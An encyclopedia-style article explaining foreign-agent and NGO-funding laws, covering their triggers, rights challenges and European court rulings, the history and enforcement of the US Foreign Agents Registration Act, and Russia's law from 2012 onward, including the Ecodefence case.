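# Foreign-agent and NGO-funding laws and their use against advocacy groups

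## What foreign-agent and NGO-funding laws require

A foreign-agent law makes people or groups register with the state, and usually label themselves, because of a tie to someone abroad. Related NGO-funding laws regulate foreign money given to nongovernmental organisations (NGOs), which are private non-profit groups. These laws require a group to get a permit before it receives a foreign grant, or to pay tax on the grant. The United States passed the first foreign-agent law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), in 1938. Russia's 2012 law became the model for several later ones, and Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and El Salvador have all passed laws of this kind since 2024. Governments usually present them as transparency measures, but many of the groups that have to register see them as a way to silence critics. In the United States, groups that campaign on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence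 have also been accused of foreign influence since 2024.

In *Foreign Influence Registration Laws and Civil Society* (2024), the lawyer Nick Robinson compared 35 laws and bills for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which defends nonprofits and argues against the broader versions of these laws. The laws and bills come from very different governments but share the same basic elements.

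### Who counts as foreign, and who must register

In legal terms, the foreign principal is the person, company, group or government abroad for whom an agent is said to act. Of Robinson's 35 laws and proposals, 24 cover ties to any foreigner, including private foundations, though five of these exempt money from the European Union. Seven cover only foreign governments, political parties and bodies close to them, and the other four were proposals that did not yet have a text. The difference matters to nonprofits because many have private donors abroad. Even the narrower laws can apply broadly. Australia's register covers only foreign governments, parties and related bodies, but Australian universities have complained that it takes in ordinary academic dealings with foreign universities that receive state money.

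Some laws apply to anyone who does the covered work, as in the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Australia. Others apply only to nonprofits, as Hungary's 2017 law did and Kyrgyzstan's 2024 law does. Covering only nonprofits is an odd way to address secret lobbying by foreign states, since a state can hire a public relations firm instead. According to ECNL's *International standards on access to foreign funding for CSOs*, the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, thinks a state needs a specific justification for placing reporting duties on associations and not on businesses.

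### Direction or money

Most of the legal argument is about the trigger, the condition that brings a group under the law. Under an agency trigger, the law applies only if a group acts at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. Under a funding trigger, it applies if the group receives money from abroad, whether or not the donor directs the group's work. Many funding triggers have a funding threshold, the sum or share of income above which the law applies.

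A health charity might get 25% of its income from a private foundation abroad that gives it no instructions. Some laws would require the charity to register, and others would not.

| Rule | Example | Must the charity register? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at a foreigner's order or request, or under its direction or control | United States, FARA | No; the grant alone does not make it an agent |
| Any foreign money, plus political activity | Kyrgyzstan, 2024 | Yes, once it tries to influence health policy |
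| More than 20% of income from abroad | Georgia, 2024 | Yes, whatever its work |
| More than about €23,500 a year from abroad | Hungary, 2017 | Yes, if its total income is above about €94,000 |
| More than half the budget from foreign governments | Israel, 2016 | No |

An organization can also cross a threshold set as a share of income without receiving any more foreign money. A charity that gets 18% of its income from abroad will cross a 20% threshold if it loses domestic donations worth a sixth of its total budget.

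A funding trigger is easier to enforce than one based on foreign instructions, because a bank transfer leaves a record, while instructions can be given in private conversation. But a lawyer who has represented Russian NGOs on the register pointed out in The Conversation in 2023 that under such laws nobody has to prove that the group acts on anyone's behalf, which is what the word "agent" means. An essay in Lawfare argues that local human rights activists pursue their own principles even when foreign governments provide most of their money, but it concedes that the money amplifies some local voices and so shapes domestic politics. A defender of funding triggers could add that donors choose whom to fund, and that a group that wants its grant renewed may do what the donor wants without being told.

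Agency triggers are also vague, because it is not always clear what counts as a "request". Robinson reports that this word in FARA has caused confusion about who must register. If the foundation's programme officer emails the charity to suggest that it brief the health minister, that might count as a request from a foreign principal, and the "no" in the table's first row would become "perhaps".

### What the laws cover and what they demand

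Some laws set little or no limit on the activities they cover. Hungary's applied to almost anything a nonprofit might do, with exemptions for religious associations, some sports associations and certain others. More often the law covers only political activity, but usually defines it much more broadly than elections or lobbying. FARA's definition includes anything a person believes will influence the government or any section of the public on domestic or foreign policy. Robinson notes that such wording can cover a nonpartisan report on how a government might improve healthcare, which the health charity might write. In a 2024 survey of these laws, Human Rights Watch found that they can also cover election monitoring, opinion polls and expert legal opinions. Britain's 2023 scheme is narrower. It applies to people whom a foreign power directs to approach ministers, members of parliament, candidates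 or senior officials, to address the public without making the foreign power's role clear, or to hand out money for political influence.

Registration may involve little more than filing a form and being listed in a public register, but it can also require a second set of accounts. Kazakhstan requires groups to detail how their programmes will use foreign money. Kyrgyzstan requires an annual audit and lets its justice ministry suspend a group for up to six months. A Ukrainian bill of 2020, later withdrawn, would have made senior staff take a polygraph test. Many laws also make groups print a label such as "foreign agent" or "organisation supported from abroad" on their publications. Some ban registered groups from certain activities. Nicaragua, for example, bars them from intervening in domestic or foreign policy.

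Under a permit rule, the government must approve a foreign grant before anyone pays it. China, India, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan have rules of this type. Voule (2022), in *Access to resources*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council by its expert on freedom of association, describes the Indian version. A group must hold a registration that lasts up to five years, may spend no more than 20% of its foreign money on administration (which includes rent and many salaries), and can receive no foreign money if officials find the group to be of a political nature. Taxes on foreign funding are rarer. A Salvadoran bill of 2021 proposed to take 40% of every foreign payment to a registered agent. Under a register, the health charity keeps its grant but has more paperwork and a damaged reputation, whereas a permit rule lets an official stop the grant altogether.

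Penalties do not neatly separate the mild laws from the harsh ones. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia all allow prison terms of up to five years. Hungary's fines ranged from roughly €25 to €2,270, but a group that ignored repeated notices could be dissolved, which is a more serious threat to a nonprofit than the fines.

### Why governments want these laws

Governments most often justify these laws on grounds of sovereignty. Robinson (2024), in *The Regulation of Foreign Funding of Nonprofits in a Democracy*, distinguishes two versions of this argument. The first is that a rival state may pay groups to disrupt elections or promote causes that damage the country. The second is that even well-meant foreign money gives donors power over public life. This complaint carries particular weight in poorer countries, where critics say such influence resembles colonial rule.

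A second reason is that citizens should know who funds the advocacy they hear. The Hungarian government's *We are committed to transparency of non-governmental organisations* (2020) quotes the justice minister, Judit Varga, who called transparent NGO funding a "legitimate expectation on the part of society" and pointed out that the EU keeps its own register of organisations that try to influence its decisions. *Contextualizing Corruption*, an American article on election money in the *Cardozo Law Review*, provides a theoretical basis. It argues that it may be desirable in a democracy for officials to respond to citizens who support them, but that no theory of self-government justifies responding in the same way to foreign financiers. That seems right for election spending, but the argument is weaker for a charity's report on hospital waiting lists, which can influence officials only by persuading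 them.

Foreign governments also run covert operations. Reason, an American magazine that is sceptical of FARA, listed several recent cases, including the conviction of Senator Bob Menendez for taking bribes from Egyptian military intelligence. *Paid, Hidden, and Legal*, from the newsletter Hacking But Legal, describes an indictment over money from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Prosecutors allege that the founders of an American media company told others that the money came from a European financier who did not exist, while privately calling their investors "the Russians".

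Governments also cite money laundering and terrorist financing, which is the weakest of their reasons. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards on both, asks for proportionate measures aimed at organisations with an identified risk. A rule that covers every nonprofit with a foreign donor is neither proportionate nor aimed at identified risk.

### The objections

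Few opponents of these laws deny that some disclosure is justified. Human Rights Watch calls tracking the influence of money in politics a legitimate aim, and Robinson accepts that well-drafted registers can support open government. However, Pousadela (2025), writing for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, says the real purpose of foreign-agent laws is control. Readers can weigh the practical objections without deciding what motivates the laws.

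One objection to these laws is that spies do not register. An Australian parliamentary review concluded in 2023 that the country's scheme had "failed to achieve its intended purpose". A good reply is that failing to register is itself a crime, so prosecutors have something to charge when they find a hidden principal, as in the RT case. That supports a law against concealed foreign direction, but it is a much weaker argument for a law triggered by foreign funding that mainly affects groups receiving their grants openly through a bank.

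The labels also carry stigma and can mislead even when they are accurate. The health charity is "supported from abroad", but printing that phrase above its advice on vaccines suggests that someone abroad wrote the advice. Pousadela writes that in countries where "foreign agent" means spy, groups must choose between accepting the label and closing. Others stay off the register by giving up foreign money or policy work, both of which are lawful. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful activity for fear of a law's consequences.

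Vague terms make these laws easy to enforce selectively. If "political activity" can mean almost any public statement, many groups are in breach at any moment, and officials can choose which to pursue. Robinson adds that an audit or a missed filing attracts far less attention, at home or abroad, than a police raid.

Finally, domestic money often cannot replace what a group loses. Robinson argues that the remaining donors are a small circle of rich individuals, companies and the government itself, each with its own interests. He cites an estimate that 32% of philanthropic capital in India in 2018–2019 came from abroad and 36% from corporate giving that the law requires. OBCT's *The real problem with 'foreign agent' laws isn't foreign funding* (2026), from a research centre on the Balkans and the Caucasus, goes further and calls the absence of domestic funding the deeper threat. This objection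 applies most strongly to groups that criticise the government or large companies, because those are among the remaining donors.

Both supporters and opponents of these laws appeal to self-government, which Robinson thinks is the strongest argument for each side. Supporters argue that a people should decide its own affairs without outsiders, while opponents argue that it also has a right to hear what outsiders know. The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn made the latter argument in 1948, saying that the freedom at stake belongs to the citizens who listen. Robinson separates decisions from debate. He thinks the state may closely regulate elections and lobbying, which lead directly to decisions, but should leave general public discussion mostly free. In an earlier article, *“Foreign Agents” in an Interconnected World* (2020), he argued that the case for disclosure rules is strongest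 when a foreign government or party clearly directs the agent and the work is lobbying or electioneering. That is a substantial concession from a critic. The health charity would meet neither condition.

### Rights, proportionality and the two European courts

Three rights come up in nearly every case. The first, freedom of association, protects both forming and running a group, and the Council of Europe's *States should enable NGOs to access foreign funding, say Venice Commission experts* (2019) describes seeking money as an "inherent part" of that right. The second is freedom of expression, because much of the activity these laws cover is speech. The European Court of Human Rights read these two rights together when it ruled on Russia's law (Voorhoof, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2022). The third is donor privacy. In its ruling on Hungary's law, the Court of Justice of the European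 Union (2020) held that publishing a donor's name, city and gift limits the right to private life, and that giving money to a group that takes part in public debate does not make the donor a public figure.

None of these rights is absolute. Courts accept a restriction if it is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary to achieve it. Voule sets out the steps of this test under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on these freedoms. The law must be clear enough for people to know how to obey it. It must pursue an aim that the treaty recognises, such as national security or public order. The measure must be able to achieve that aim, and no milder measure that would do so may be available. The burden and the penalties must also fit the seriousness of the wrong. The state has to make the case at each step,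 and it has to point to a real rather than hypothetical threat.

A rule that makes the health charity print a label on every leaflet would probably have a legitimate aim, since the EU court accepted that some groups have enough influence on public debate to justify transparency about their funding. But the state would also have to explain why the rule covers a small clinic network as well as groups with real political influence, and why a line in the charity's published accounts would not inform the public just as well. If the state cites security, the EU court requires a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat", which statistics showing growth in foreign funding do not establish. Voule, who is stricter, thinks that permit rules fail the test outright. He treats compulsory publication of a group's finances as a severe restriction, justified mainly for political parties, paid lobbyists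 and the spending of public funds.

Two European courts apply versions of this test. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, binds the 27 EU member states. It enforces EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the free movement of capital, which covers charitable grants. Grants from outside the EU are also covered, although states may restrict them more heavily. The European Commission can sue a member state in this court. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission can ask the court for financial penalties, as the court noted in its press release on the Hungarian case, *The restrictions imposed by Hungary on the financing of civil organisations* (2020).

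The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is part of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and larger. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights and binds the council's 46 members, which include every EU state as well as Britain, Turkey, Ukraine and Georgia. An NGO can bring its own complaint there after going through its national courts. The Luxembourg court gives freedom of association the same meaning as the Convention does, so Strasbourg rulings also influence the Luxembourg court. They have less effect on a government that leaves the council. Russia had left by the time the Strasbourg court ruled against its law in 2022, and it ignored the judgment. Neither court has authority over the United States, India, Kyrgyzstan or Nicaragua. All four have joined the UN covenant, but the committee that oversees it cannot force a government to comply.

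## The United States, 1938–2015: the first foreign-agent law

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act to expose Nazi propaganda. A special House committee that began work in 1934 had found that the German government was running an extensive underground propaganda operation through American firms and citizens, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016). A 1937 House report added that the consul of a foreign nation had made many of the payments for this work in cash, which suggested that the work would not stand scrutiny.

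Congress required people who spread propaganda on a foreigner's behalf to register, but did not ban the propaganda itself. Registration was meant to let the public judge their statements knowing who was behind them. The 1937 report also expressed the belief that "the spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter such propaganda. The law thus had two aims from the start, to inform the audience and to discourage the speaker, and Supreme Court justices were still arguing about them half a century later.

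According to FARA.us (2026), a law firm's site on the Act, early targets included the aviator Laura Ingalls, who had received money from the German Embassy and was charged in 1941. In 1942 Congress added the term "political propaganda" to the Act and required agents to label such material.

### Who counts as an agent

Under the *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938*, as later amended, a foreign principal can be a government, a London charity, a Swiss company or a retired teacher in Toronto. It can also be an American citizen who has settled in Paris, because the exception for citizens covers only those whose permanent home is in the United States.

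Whether a person is an agent depends on their relationship with the foreign principal and on their activity. They must be the principal's agent, representative, employee or servant, or act in any other capacity at its order or request, or under its direction or control. They must also do at least one of the following in the United States, on the principal's behalf or in its interests: engage in political activity, work as a publicist or political consultant, raise or hand out money, or represent the principal before federal officials. Someone who does these things on their own initiative is not an agent.

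The definition also mentions foreign funding, but receiving it does not by itself make someone an agent. The order or request can come from a foreign principal or from an intermediary, meaning a person any of whose activities are "financed, or subsidized in whole or in major part by a foreign principal". The funding test applies to the intermediary who gives the order, not the person who carries it out. Without this clause, a foreign government could avoid the law by paying an American front group to hire its lobbyists. The governments of Russia and Georgia later cited FARA as a model for laws that do depend on foreign money.

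Accepting a grant from its foundation abroad therefore does not make the health charity an agent, but the clause could still affect people who work for the charity. Suppose the foundation pays the whole cost of a vaccination campaign, and the charity hires an advertising agency to run it. The agency is then acting at the request of a group with an activity financed entirely from abroad. Whether it must register depends on whether the campaign is "for or in the interests of" the foundation, which the Act does not define. Almost every donor has some interest in the success of what it funds. If that were enough, the clause would in effect require contractors to register because the work was funded from abroad.

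A campaign counts as political activity even if it changes nobody's mind, because the definition depends on what the person believes or intends. Some of the other roles are even broader. A "publicity agent" is anyone who publishes information of any kind, and an "information-service employee" can be anyone who publishes facts about social or economic conditions in another country. If a Danish hospital group asked the charity to post an account of Danish waiting lists, the charity might become an agent without mentioning American policy.

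### Exemptions, duties and penalties

Because these definitions are so broad, the exemptions are important. People need not register if they engage "only" in genuine religious, scholastic, academic, scientific or artistic work. A laboratory that publishes research for a foreign sponsor would be exempt. If it then urged Congress, at the sponsor's request, to act on the research, it would no longer be engaged only in science and would need another exemption.

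Since 1995, an exemption has let agents who lobby for private foreign principals register instead under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires less detail. Agents of foreign governments and political parties cannot use it. The exemption is useful to a nonprofit that lobbies at a foreign foundation's request, but not to a group that only addresses the public, because such a group has no lobbying to register.

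The law also exempts private, nonpolitical trade and "other activities not serving predominantly a foreign interest". The second exemption is vague, though it seems suited to charities. Officials in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which runs the register, told the Inspector General that they struggled to decide whether the exemptions covered think tanks, NGOs and campus groups that may take money and direction from foreign governments. These groups generally say that they act independently or do not serve a foreign interest. There are separate exemptions for diplomats, lawyers in court proceedings and people who collect money for medical aid, food or clothing. American news organisations do not count as agents if they are at least 80% American-owned and take no foreign financing or direction.

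Anyone else who becomes an agent has ten days to file a sworn statement. The statement must list every employee and their work, the terms of every agreement with the foreign principal, including oral ones, and the money received and spent over the previous 60 days. The registration file is public, and the agent must update it every six months. An agent who sends informational material to two or more people must give the department copies within 48 hours and conspicuously label the material as distributed on behalf of the foreign principal. Agents must also keep their accounts open to inspectors until three years after the work ends.

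A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The maximum for labelling offences is six months and $5,000. Foreign citizens can also be deported. Officers and directors are personally responsible for making their organisation register, and they remain responsible after it dissolves. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction without bringing a criminal charge.

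FARA is often confused with Section 951, a separate law that makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. FBI agents told the Inspector General's auditors that they regarded cases under either law as "FARA cases". Officials in the National Security Division described Section 951 as "espionage lite" because it generally involves clandestine behaviour or a link to an intelligence service. Section 951 is broader than FARA in one respect, because it covers nonpolitical acts, but it applies only to agents of governments, so a foreign private foundation's grantee could violate FARA but not Section 951.

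### The prosecution of W. E. B. Du Bois

The Stockholm Appeal of 1950 was an international petition to ban atomic weapons and to treat any government that used them as a war criminal. That April, the scholar and civil-rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois and several other activists founded the Peace Information Center, which circulated the petition in the United States. More than 2.5 million Americans signed it. The Soviet Union also supported the petition, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson called it a "propaganda trick", as Burden-Stelly (2019) recounts in *In Battle for Peace During 'Scoundrel Time'*, a history sympathetic to Du Bois.

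In August the Justice Department asked the Center to register. Its executive secretary, Abbott Simon, replied that the Center was an American organisation responsible only to itself. According to FARA.us' *A Look Back*, the department repeated its demand, and Du Bois wrote to the Attorney General to propose a meeting but got no answer. The Center closed in October, but in February 1951 a grand jury indicted it along with Du Bois and four colleagues.

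The alleged foreign principal was the Committee of the World Congress of the Defenders of Peace, the Paris body that had issued the Appeal. Prosecutors charged that the Center had served as its publicity agent, reported information to it and circulated the petition at its request. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act violated freedom of speech. Judge Alexander Holtzoff of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused in *United States v. Peace Information Center* (1951). He reasoned that the Act only required people in a certain occupation to identify themselves, much as a state may require doctors and lawyers to register, and did not stop anyone from saying anything. He also thought that a few borderline cases did not make the definitions too vague.

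The trial opened on 8 November 1951. The Center had undoubtedly circulated the Appeal, but the government lacked convincing evidence that the Paris committee had asked it to. The main government witness was O. John Rogge, a former Assistant Attorney General. The activists had founded the Center in his home, and he testified that its real purpose was to promote Soviet foreign policy. His testimony was discredited, according to National Guardian's *DuBois and 4 go free; judge throws charges out* (1951), a report in a left-wing weekly that supported the defendants. Rogge was a vice-president of the World Peace Council, as the Paris committee was later called, and when he registered as an agent of Yugoslavia he had denied that the council was his foreign principal.

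The prosecutors then argued that they did not need to prove any agreement between the Center and the committee, or even that the committee knew about the relationship. Judge Matthew McGuire asked whether Congress had really said that salt could be pepper, and the government's lawyer replied that it had. On 20 November McGuire acquitted the remaining defendants without sending the case to the jury, because he would have been asking jurors to "speculate on a speculation". He had already acquitted Sylvia Soloff because she was only an employee.

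The government's theory had some basis in the law's wording at the time. The 1942 amendments had loosened the definition of an agent to help prosecutors deal with Nazi propagandists, and the department later complained that McGuire had relied on court opinions from before the change. But the theory would have let prosecutors treat shared opinions as evidence of agency, so anyone who reprinted a foreign petition because they agreed with it would have been at risk. Bernard Jaffe, a defence lawyer, called this method "parallelism", under which a person who took the same position as the Communists was as guilty as a Communist.

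The defendants had been under indictment for nine months and had spent more than $35,000 on their defence. Du Bois, who also lost his passport, later wrote, "It is not enough to be innocent in order to escape punishment." The agency trigger, which required prosecutors to prove a link with Paris, saved the defendants from prison, but only 15 months after the first demand, when the Center had been closed for a year.

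### The 1966 amendments and the meaning of "request"

By the 1960s Congress was less worried about subversion than about lobbying. In 1962 the Senate authorised an investigation of people who worked for foreign governments without being diplomats. The Foreign Relations Committee questioned 15 of them in closed session, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. Rep. No. 89-143* (1965). In 1963 the Senate extended the inquiry to agents of private foreign principals. The committee concluded that several had violated the spirit of the Act.

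The 1966 amendments shifted the Act's focus to people who try to influence government decisions, and introduced the term "political activities". They also narrowed the definition of an agent. The House committee explained in its report on the bill, *H. Rep. No. 89-1470* (1966), that the old wording could cover people merely exercising their own rights of speech and petition in ways that happened to benefit foreign interests. That description fits the Peace Information Center well. The committee thought such broad coverage might have been desirable in 1942 but was no longer warranted.

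Since then the government has had to prove that an agent acted at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. In 1951 a domestic organisation that took a foreign subsidy could itself count as a foreign principal, so people who worked for it might have to register even if no foreigner had any interest in what they did. Under the current text, the work must be for or in the interests of the principal abroad.

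Congress left the word "request" in the Act, and the word's meaning was disputed in a case about Northern Ireland. The Irish Northern Aid Committee, an American group, had registered in 1971 under threat of enforcement and named a committee in Belfast as its foreign principal. The government sued in 1977 and later argued that the real principal was the Irish Republican Army. The group replied that it could not be an agent of the IRA unless the IRA controlled it.

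In *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that FARA requires the same control as ordinary agency law. Ordinary agency law requires control because an agent can make binding commitments for the principal. FARA is concerned only with whether the public should know about the relationship, and for that purpose a request can be enough. The judges worried, however, that the everyday meaning of "request" would cover far too much. Under that meaning, they pointed out, every American who answered an appeal for victims of the Italian earthquake would have become an agent of Italy. They therefore placed a "request" under the Act somewhere "between a command and a plea", and said courts should consider whether the foreign principal approached particular people or a small, identifiable group, and whether it asked for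 something specific.

They also discussed a congressman who visits Turkey, hears the government's case for certain policies and supports them when he gets home. In their view he is not an agent, because he acts independently and only happens to benefit Turkey. This result is sensible but hard to derive from the two tests alone, since Turkish officials might well have asked a particular congressman to support a particular bill. The distinction seems to depend on whether the person acts for the foreigner or out of conviction, which is often difficult to prove either way.

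The ruling does little to help the health charity, because the programme officer's email about briefing the health minister would ask one recipient to take a specific action. The charity's best defence would be that it was planning the briefing anyway.

### Canadian films and the word "propaganda"

In January 1983 the Justice Department notified the National Film Board of Canada that three of its films were "political propaganda" under the Act. One, *If You Love This Planet*, was about the effects of nuclear war and won an Oscar that year. The other two were about acid rain. The board is a Canadian government body, and its New York office had been registered as its agent since 1947. Barry Keene, a California state senator who wanted to show the films, sued because he did not want the public to see him as a distributor of foreign propaganda.

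Keene challenged the Act's use of the term "political propaganda" for material that had to be labelled. The required label named the agent and its foreign principal and said that registration did not mean the government approved of the contents. The term itself did not appear on the films. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act's use of the term by five votes to three. It did not decide whether the registration and labelling duties were constitutional, because those questions were not before it.

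Keene's evidence included a 1984 national Gallup poll in which 49.1% of respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a state legislative candidate who had shown the public three foreign films that the Justice Department had classified as political propaganda. The government did not dispute the figure. But the question was hypothetical, and the result cannot separate the effect of the word "propaganda" from that of the word "foreign" or the mention of the Justice Department. Respondents also did not see the label that was actually on the films. The poll is good evidence that an opponent could have used the classification against Keene, but much weaker evidence of how an audience responds to a neutral statement of who made a film.

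The Court accepted that the risk to Keene's reputation was real enough for him to sue, but it found no violation of the First Amendment. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, argued that the Act did not prevent anyone from getting or showing the films. It added information, and Keene was free to add more by explaining why he agreed with the Canadians. Stevens also thought that if the term "propaganda" had kept many foreign films off the screen, there would be evidence of it after more than forty years. He wrote that Congress may define its own terms, and that the Act's definition of propaganda was neutral because it included entirely accurate material.

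The claim about evidence is the weakest part of the opinion. In a footnote, Stevens himself cited another case in which potential customers had turned down *If You Love This Planet* because of the classification. One film does not prove a general effect, but people who decide not to show a film seldom leave a record, so we would expect little evidence even if the effect were common.

Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, joined by William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. He argued that a word's effect on speech depends on how the public understands it, not on Congress's definition, and that Congress had chosen the word "propaganda" in 1942 to discourage foreign agents. The Justice Department had said that Keene could remove the label before showing the films. Blackmun responded that if exhibitors could do that, audiences would never learn who had made the films, and the classification would damage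 the exhibitor's reputation without informing anyone. The department had told Congress in 1983 that it would support a more neutral term.

Blackmun had the stronger argument about the term "political propaganda," and Congress eventually agreed with him. In 1995 it replaced the term with "informational materials" in most of the Act, though the old wording remains in a few places. The majority's broader point, that compulsory disclosure adds to public debate, is still the main American argument for labels.

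### Seven criminal cases in fifty years

Prosecutions were once fairly common. In the numbered list in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Cases and Material*, a case from 1963 is already number 45, though some disputes take up several entries. Between 1966 and 2015 the department brought only seven criminal cases. One ended in a conviction at trial for conspiracy to violate FARA and other laws, and two defendants pleaded guilty to violating the Act. Two more pleaded guilty to other charges, and the remaining two cases were dismissed, one over a time limit and the other after the lead prosecutor resigned. The count excludes civil suits like the one against Irish Northern Aid, but the department had not sought an injunction since 1991 either.

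Officials gave the Inspector General several reasons. Prosecutors had to prove that the accused knew what they were doing, and that a foreign principal had directed and controlled them. The appeals court had held in 1982 that control was unnecessary, so the department was setting itself a higher standard than the law required. It also had no power to demand documents from suspected agents. The unit that ran the register had eight staff and preferred to write to possible agents and persuade them to register. This frustrated FBI agents. Most of those interviewed thought headquarters was slow and reluctant to approve charges, and one complained of "negative support".

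Those who did register often filed late. A congressional audit in 1974 found that 67% of registration materials missed their deadlines, according to Pattison and Taylor (1980). Four decades later the Inspector General found that 62% of initial registrations in a sample were late, though the auditors had deliberately picked registrants who seemed risky. The number of active registrants fell from a peak of 916 in 1987 to 360 at the end of 2014. Officials suspected that the filing fees introduced in 1993 and the 1995 exemption for lobbyists had caused the decline, but nobody had studied the question.

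Because the Act was lightly enforced, its broad wording seldom caused trouble for nonprofits, and courts had few chances to decide what it covered. A group unsure whether to register could ask the department for an advisory opinion, but only 14 people or organisations did so between the start of 2013 and the audit, and the department did not publish its answers.

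## Russia, 2006–2026: from a register of NGOs to a label for anyone

Between 2003 and 2005, protesters in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan overturned disputed elections and brought new leaders to power. Local NGOs, some with American or European grants, had monitored the voting and publicised the fraud. Russian leaders feared that foreign governments would use NGOs against them in the same way, and in January 2006 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that tightened state supervision of NGOs.

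Under the 2006 rules, every Russian nonprofit had to report each year to the Justice Ministry on its work and funding, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022) recounts. Groups listed foreign sources in a separate section of the form, and both they and the ministry had to put the report online. Anyone could therefore already look up whether a Russian group took money from abroad. The government later defended its foreign-agent law as a way to make funding transparent, but it never named anything that the 2006 rules had failed to reveal.

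The foreign-agent law followed another disputed election. In the winter of 2011–2012, tens of thousands of Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary vote. Golos, a foreign-funded election-monitoring group, had helped to document the fraud. Parliament passed the law, 121-FZ, in July 2012, two months after Putin returned to the presidency.

### The law of 2012

The law applied to a Russian nonprofit that received any amount of money or property from a foreign source and engaged in political activity. A foreign source could be a foreign government, foundation or private person, or a Russian organisation that had money from abroad. The money and the activity did not have to be connected, so a group that spent a German grant on office furniture and its members' fees on a protest met both conditions. The definition included activity "in the interests of foreign providers of funds" but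 was not limited to it.

Political activity meant organising or financing political actions to influence state decisions and public opinion. Health care, science, culture, charity, "the protection of flora and fauna" and several other fields were exempt. But officials ignored the exemptions once a group expressed a view on public policy, and sometimes before that. They listed the Chapayevsk Medical Association partly because it handed out free condoms and syringes. The Human Rights Resource Centre, which gave legal help to Russian NGOs, counted 70 grounds on which officials had called an activity political, including donating books to a library.

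A group that met both conditions had to apply to join the register and then label everything it published as the work of a foreign agent. It had to keep separate accounts for foreign money and report on its activities twice a year and its spending four times a year, while other nonprofits filed one report a year. It also had to pay for an annual audit, which cost between 50,000 and 250,000 roubles (about €1,250 to €8,250 at the time), however little foreign money the group had. The ministry inspected registered groups every year instead of every three years, and a tip from any member of the public could prompt an extra inspection.

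The fines were high for mostly paperwork offences. An ordinary nonprofit that failed to send officials required information could be fined 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, while a foreign agent could be fined 100,000 to 300,000. An organisation that failed to register or to use the label could be fined 300,000 to 500,000 roubles, when the monthly minimum wage was 5,205. Anyone who deliberately evaded registration could go to prison for up to two years.

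In April 2014 Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the law but tried to limit it. It said that work in an exempt field did not become political merely because the group hoped to change policy in that field. It also said that a group could avoid the register by returning foreign money, and was not responsible for what its members did on their own initiative. Officials and lower courts largely disregarded these limits and went on treating directors' personal blogs as the political activity of their organisations. The ruling had more effect on fines. It let judges set them below the minimum, though parliament soon barred judges from going below half of it.

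The law relied on groups to register themselves, and almost none did. In June 2014 parliament therefore allowed the Justice Ministry to add organisations without their consent.

### Ecodefence

Ecodefence is an environmental group from Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. It campaigned against nuclear and coal projects, above all the Baltic Nuclear Power Station, then under construction there. In June 2014 local justice officials inspected the group and found that it had received money from Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, the Nordic Council of Ministers and an organisation called Ecoinitiative. They classed its protests against the power station as political activity, along with its environmental education work and its campaign for Russia to join two treaties on environmental information and impact assessment.

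The ministry put Ecodefence on the register on 21 July. It did not claim that the German foundation or anyone else abroad had asked for the protests, and the Russian law did not require it to.

Ecodefence refused to register itself. In September a magistrate fined it for failing to do so, although the ministry had already registered it seven weeks earlier. The next fines came in July 2015, when the group and its director were penalised for not handing over accounting documents. From April 2016 to October 2017 the same magistrate's court issued warnings or fines for missing accounts every three months, which matches the timetable for quarterly reports. The court thus treated one decision not to cooperate as a series of new offences. By November 2017 judges had ruled against the group on 15 dates.

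Ecodefence presumably left most of its fines unpaid, since it later asked the Strasbourg court to reimburse only €140. In 2019 the authorities opened five criminal cases against its director, Alexandra Koroleva, for failing to comply with court orders to pay. She faced prison, left for Germany and applied for asylum. The fines were for missing paperwork, and prosecutors never had to show that she had done anything on a foreigner's behalf.

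By July 2015, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had counted at least 20 NGOs that had stopped some or all of their work because of the foreign-agent law. He also found at least 121 court decisions against NGOs and 28 in their favour.

### New restrictions and new targets, 2014–2020

At first the label mainly brought paperwork. Over the next few years parliament added bans that had nothing to do with disclosure. In November 2014 it barred listed groups from campaigning in elections or monitoring them, which ended the main work of Golos. It also barred political parties from taking donations from listed groups. In 2016 it excluded listed groups from priority state funding for providers of social services. In 2018 it took away their right to nominate prison monitors and to review draft laws for opportunities for corruption.

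Getting off the register was also hard. A procedure introduced in 2015 allowed removal after a year without foreign money or political activity. Sakhalin Environment Watch renounced foreign funding as soon as the ministry listed it, but officials refused to remove it until it returned every foreign grant it had received since it was founded.

Parliament then extended the law beyond NGOs. In November 2017 the United States required the broadcaster RT's American production company to register under FARA. Within weeks Russia created a category for foreign media, which the ministry first used against Voice of America, Current Time and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, all funded by the American government. Later extensions had less to do with retaliation, because they applied to Russian citizens. The European Court of Human Rights set them out in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), its second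 major judgment on these laws.

| Year | Who could now be listed | What made them liable |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Russian nonprofits | Any foreign money, plus political activity |
| 2017 | Foreign media | Any foreign money |
| 2019 | Individuals who helped make or spread listed media's material | Any money from abroad or from those media |
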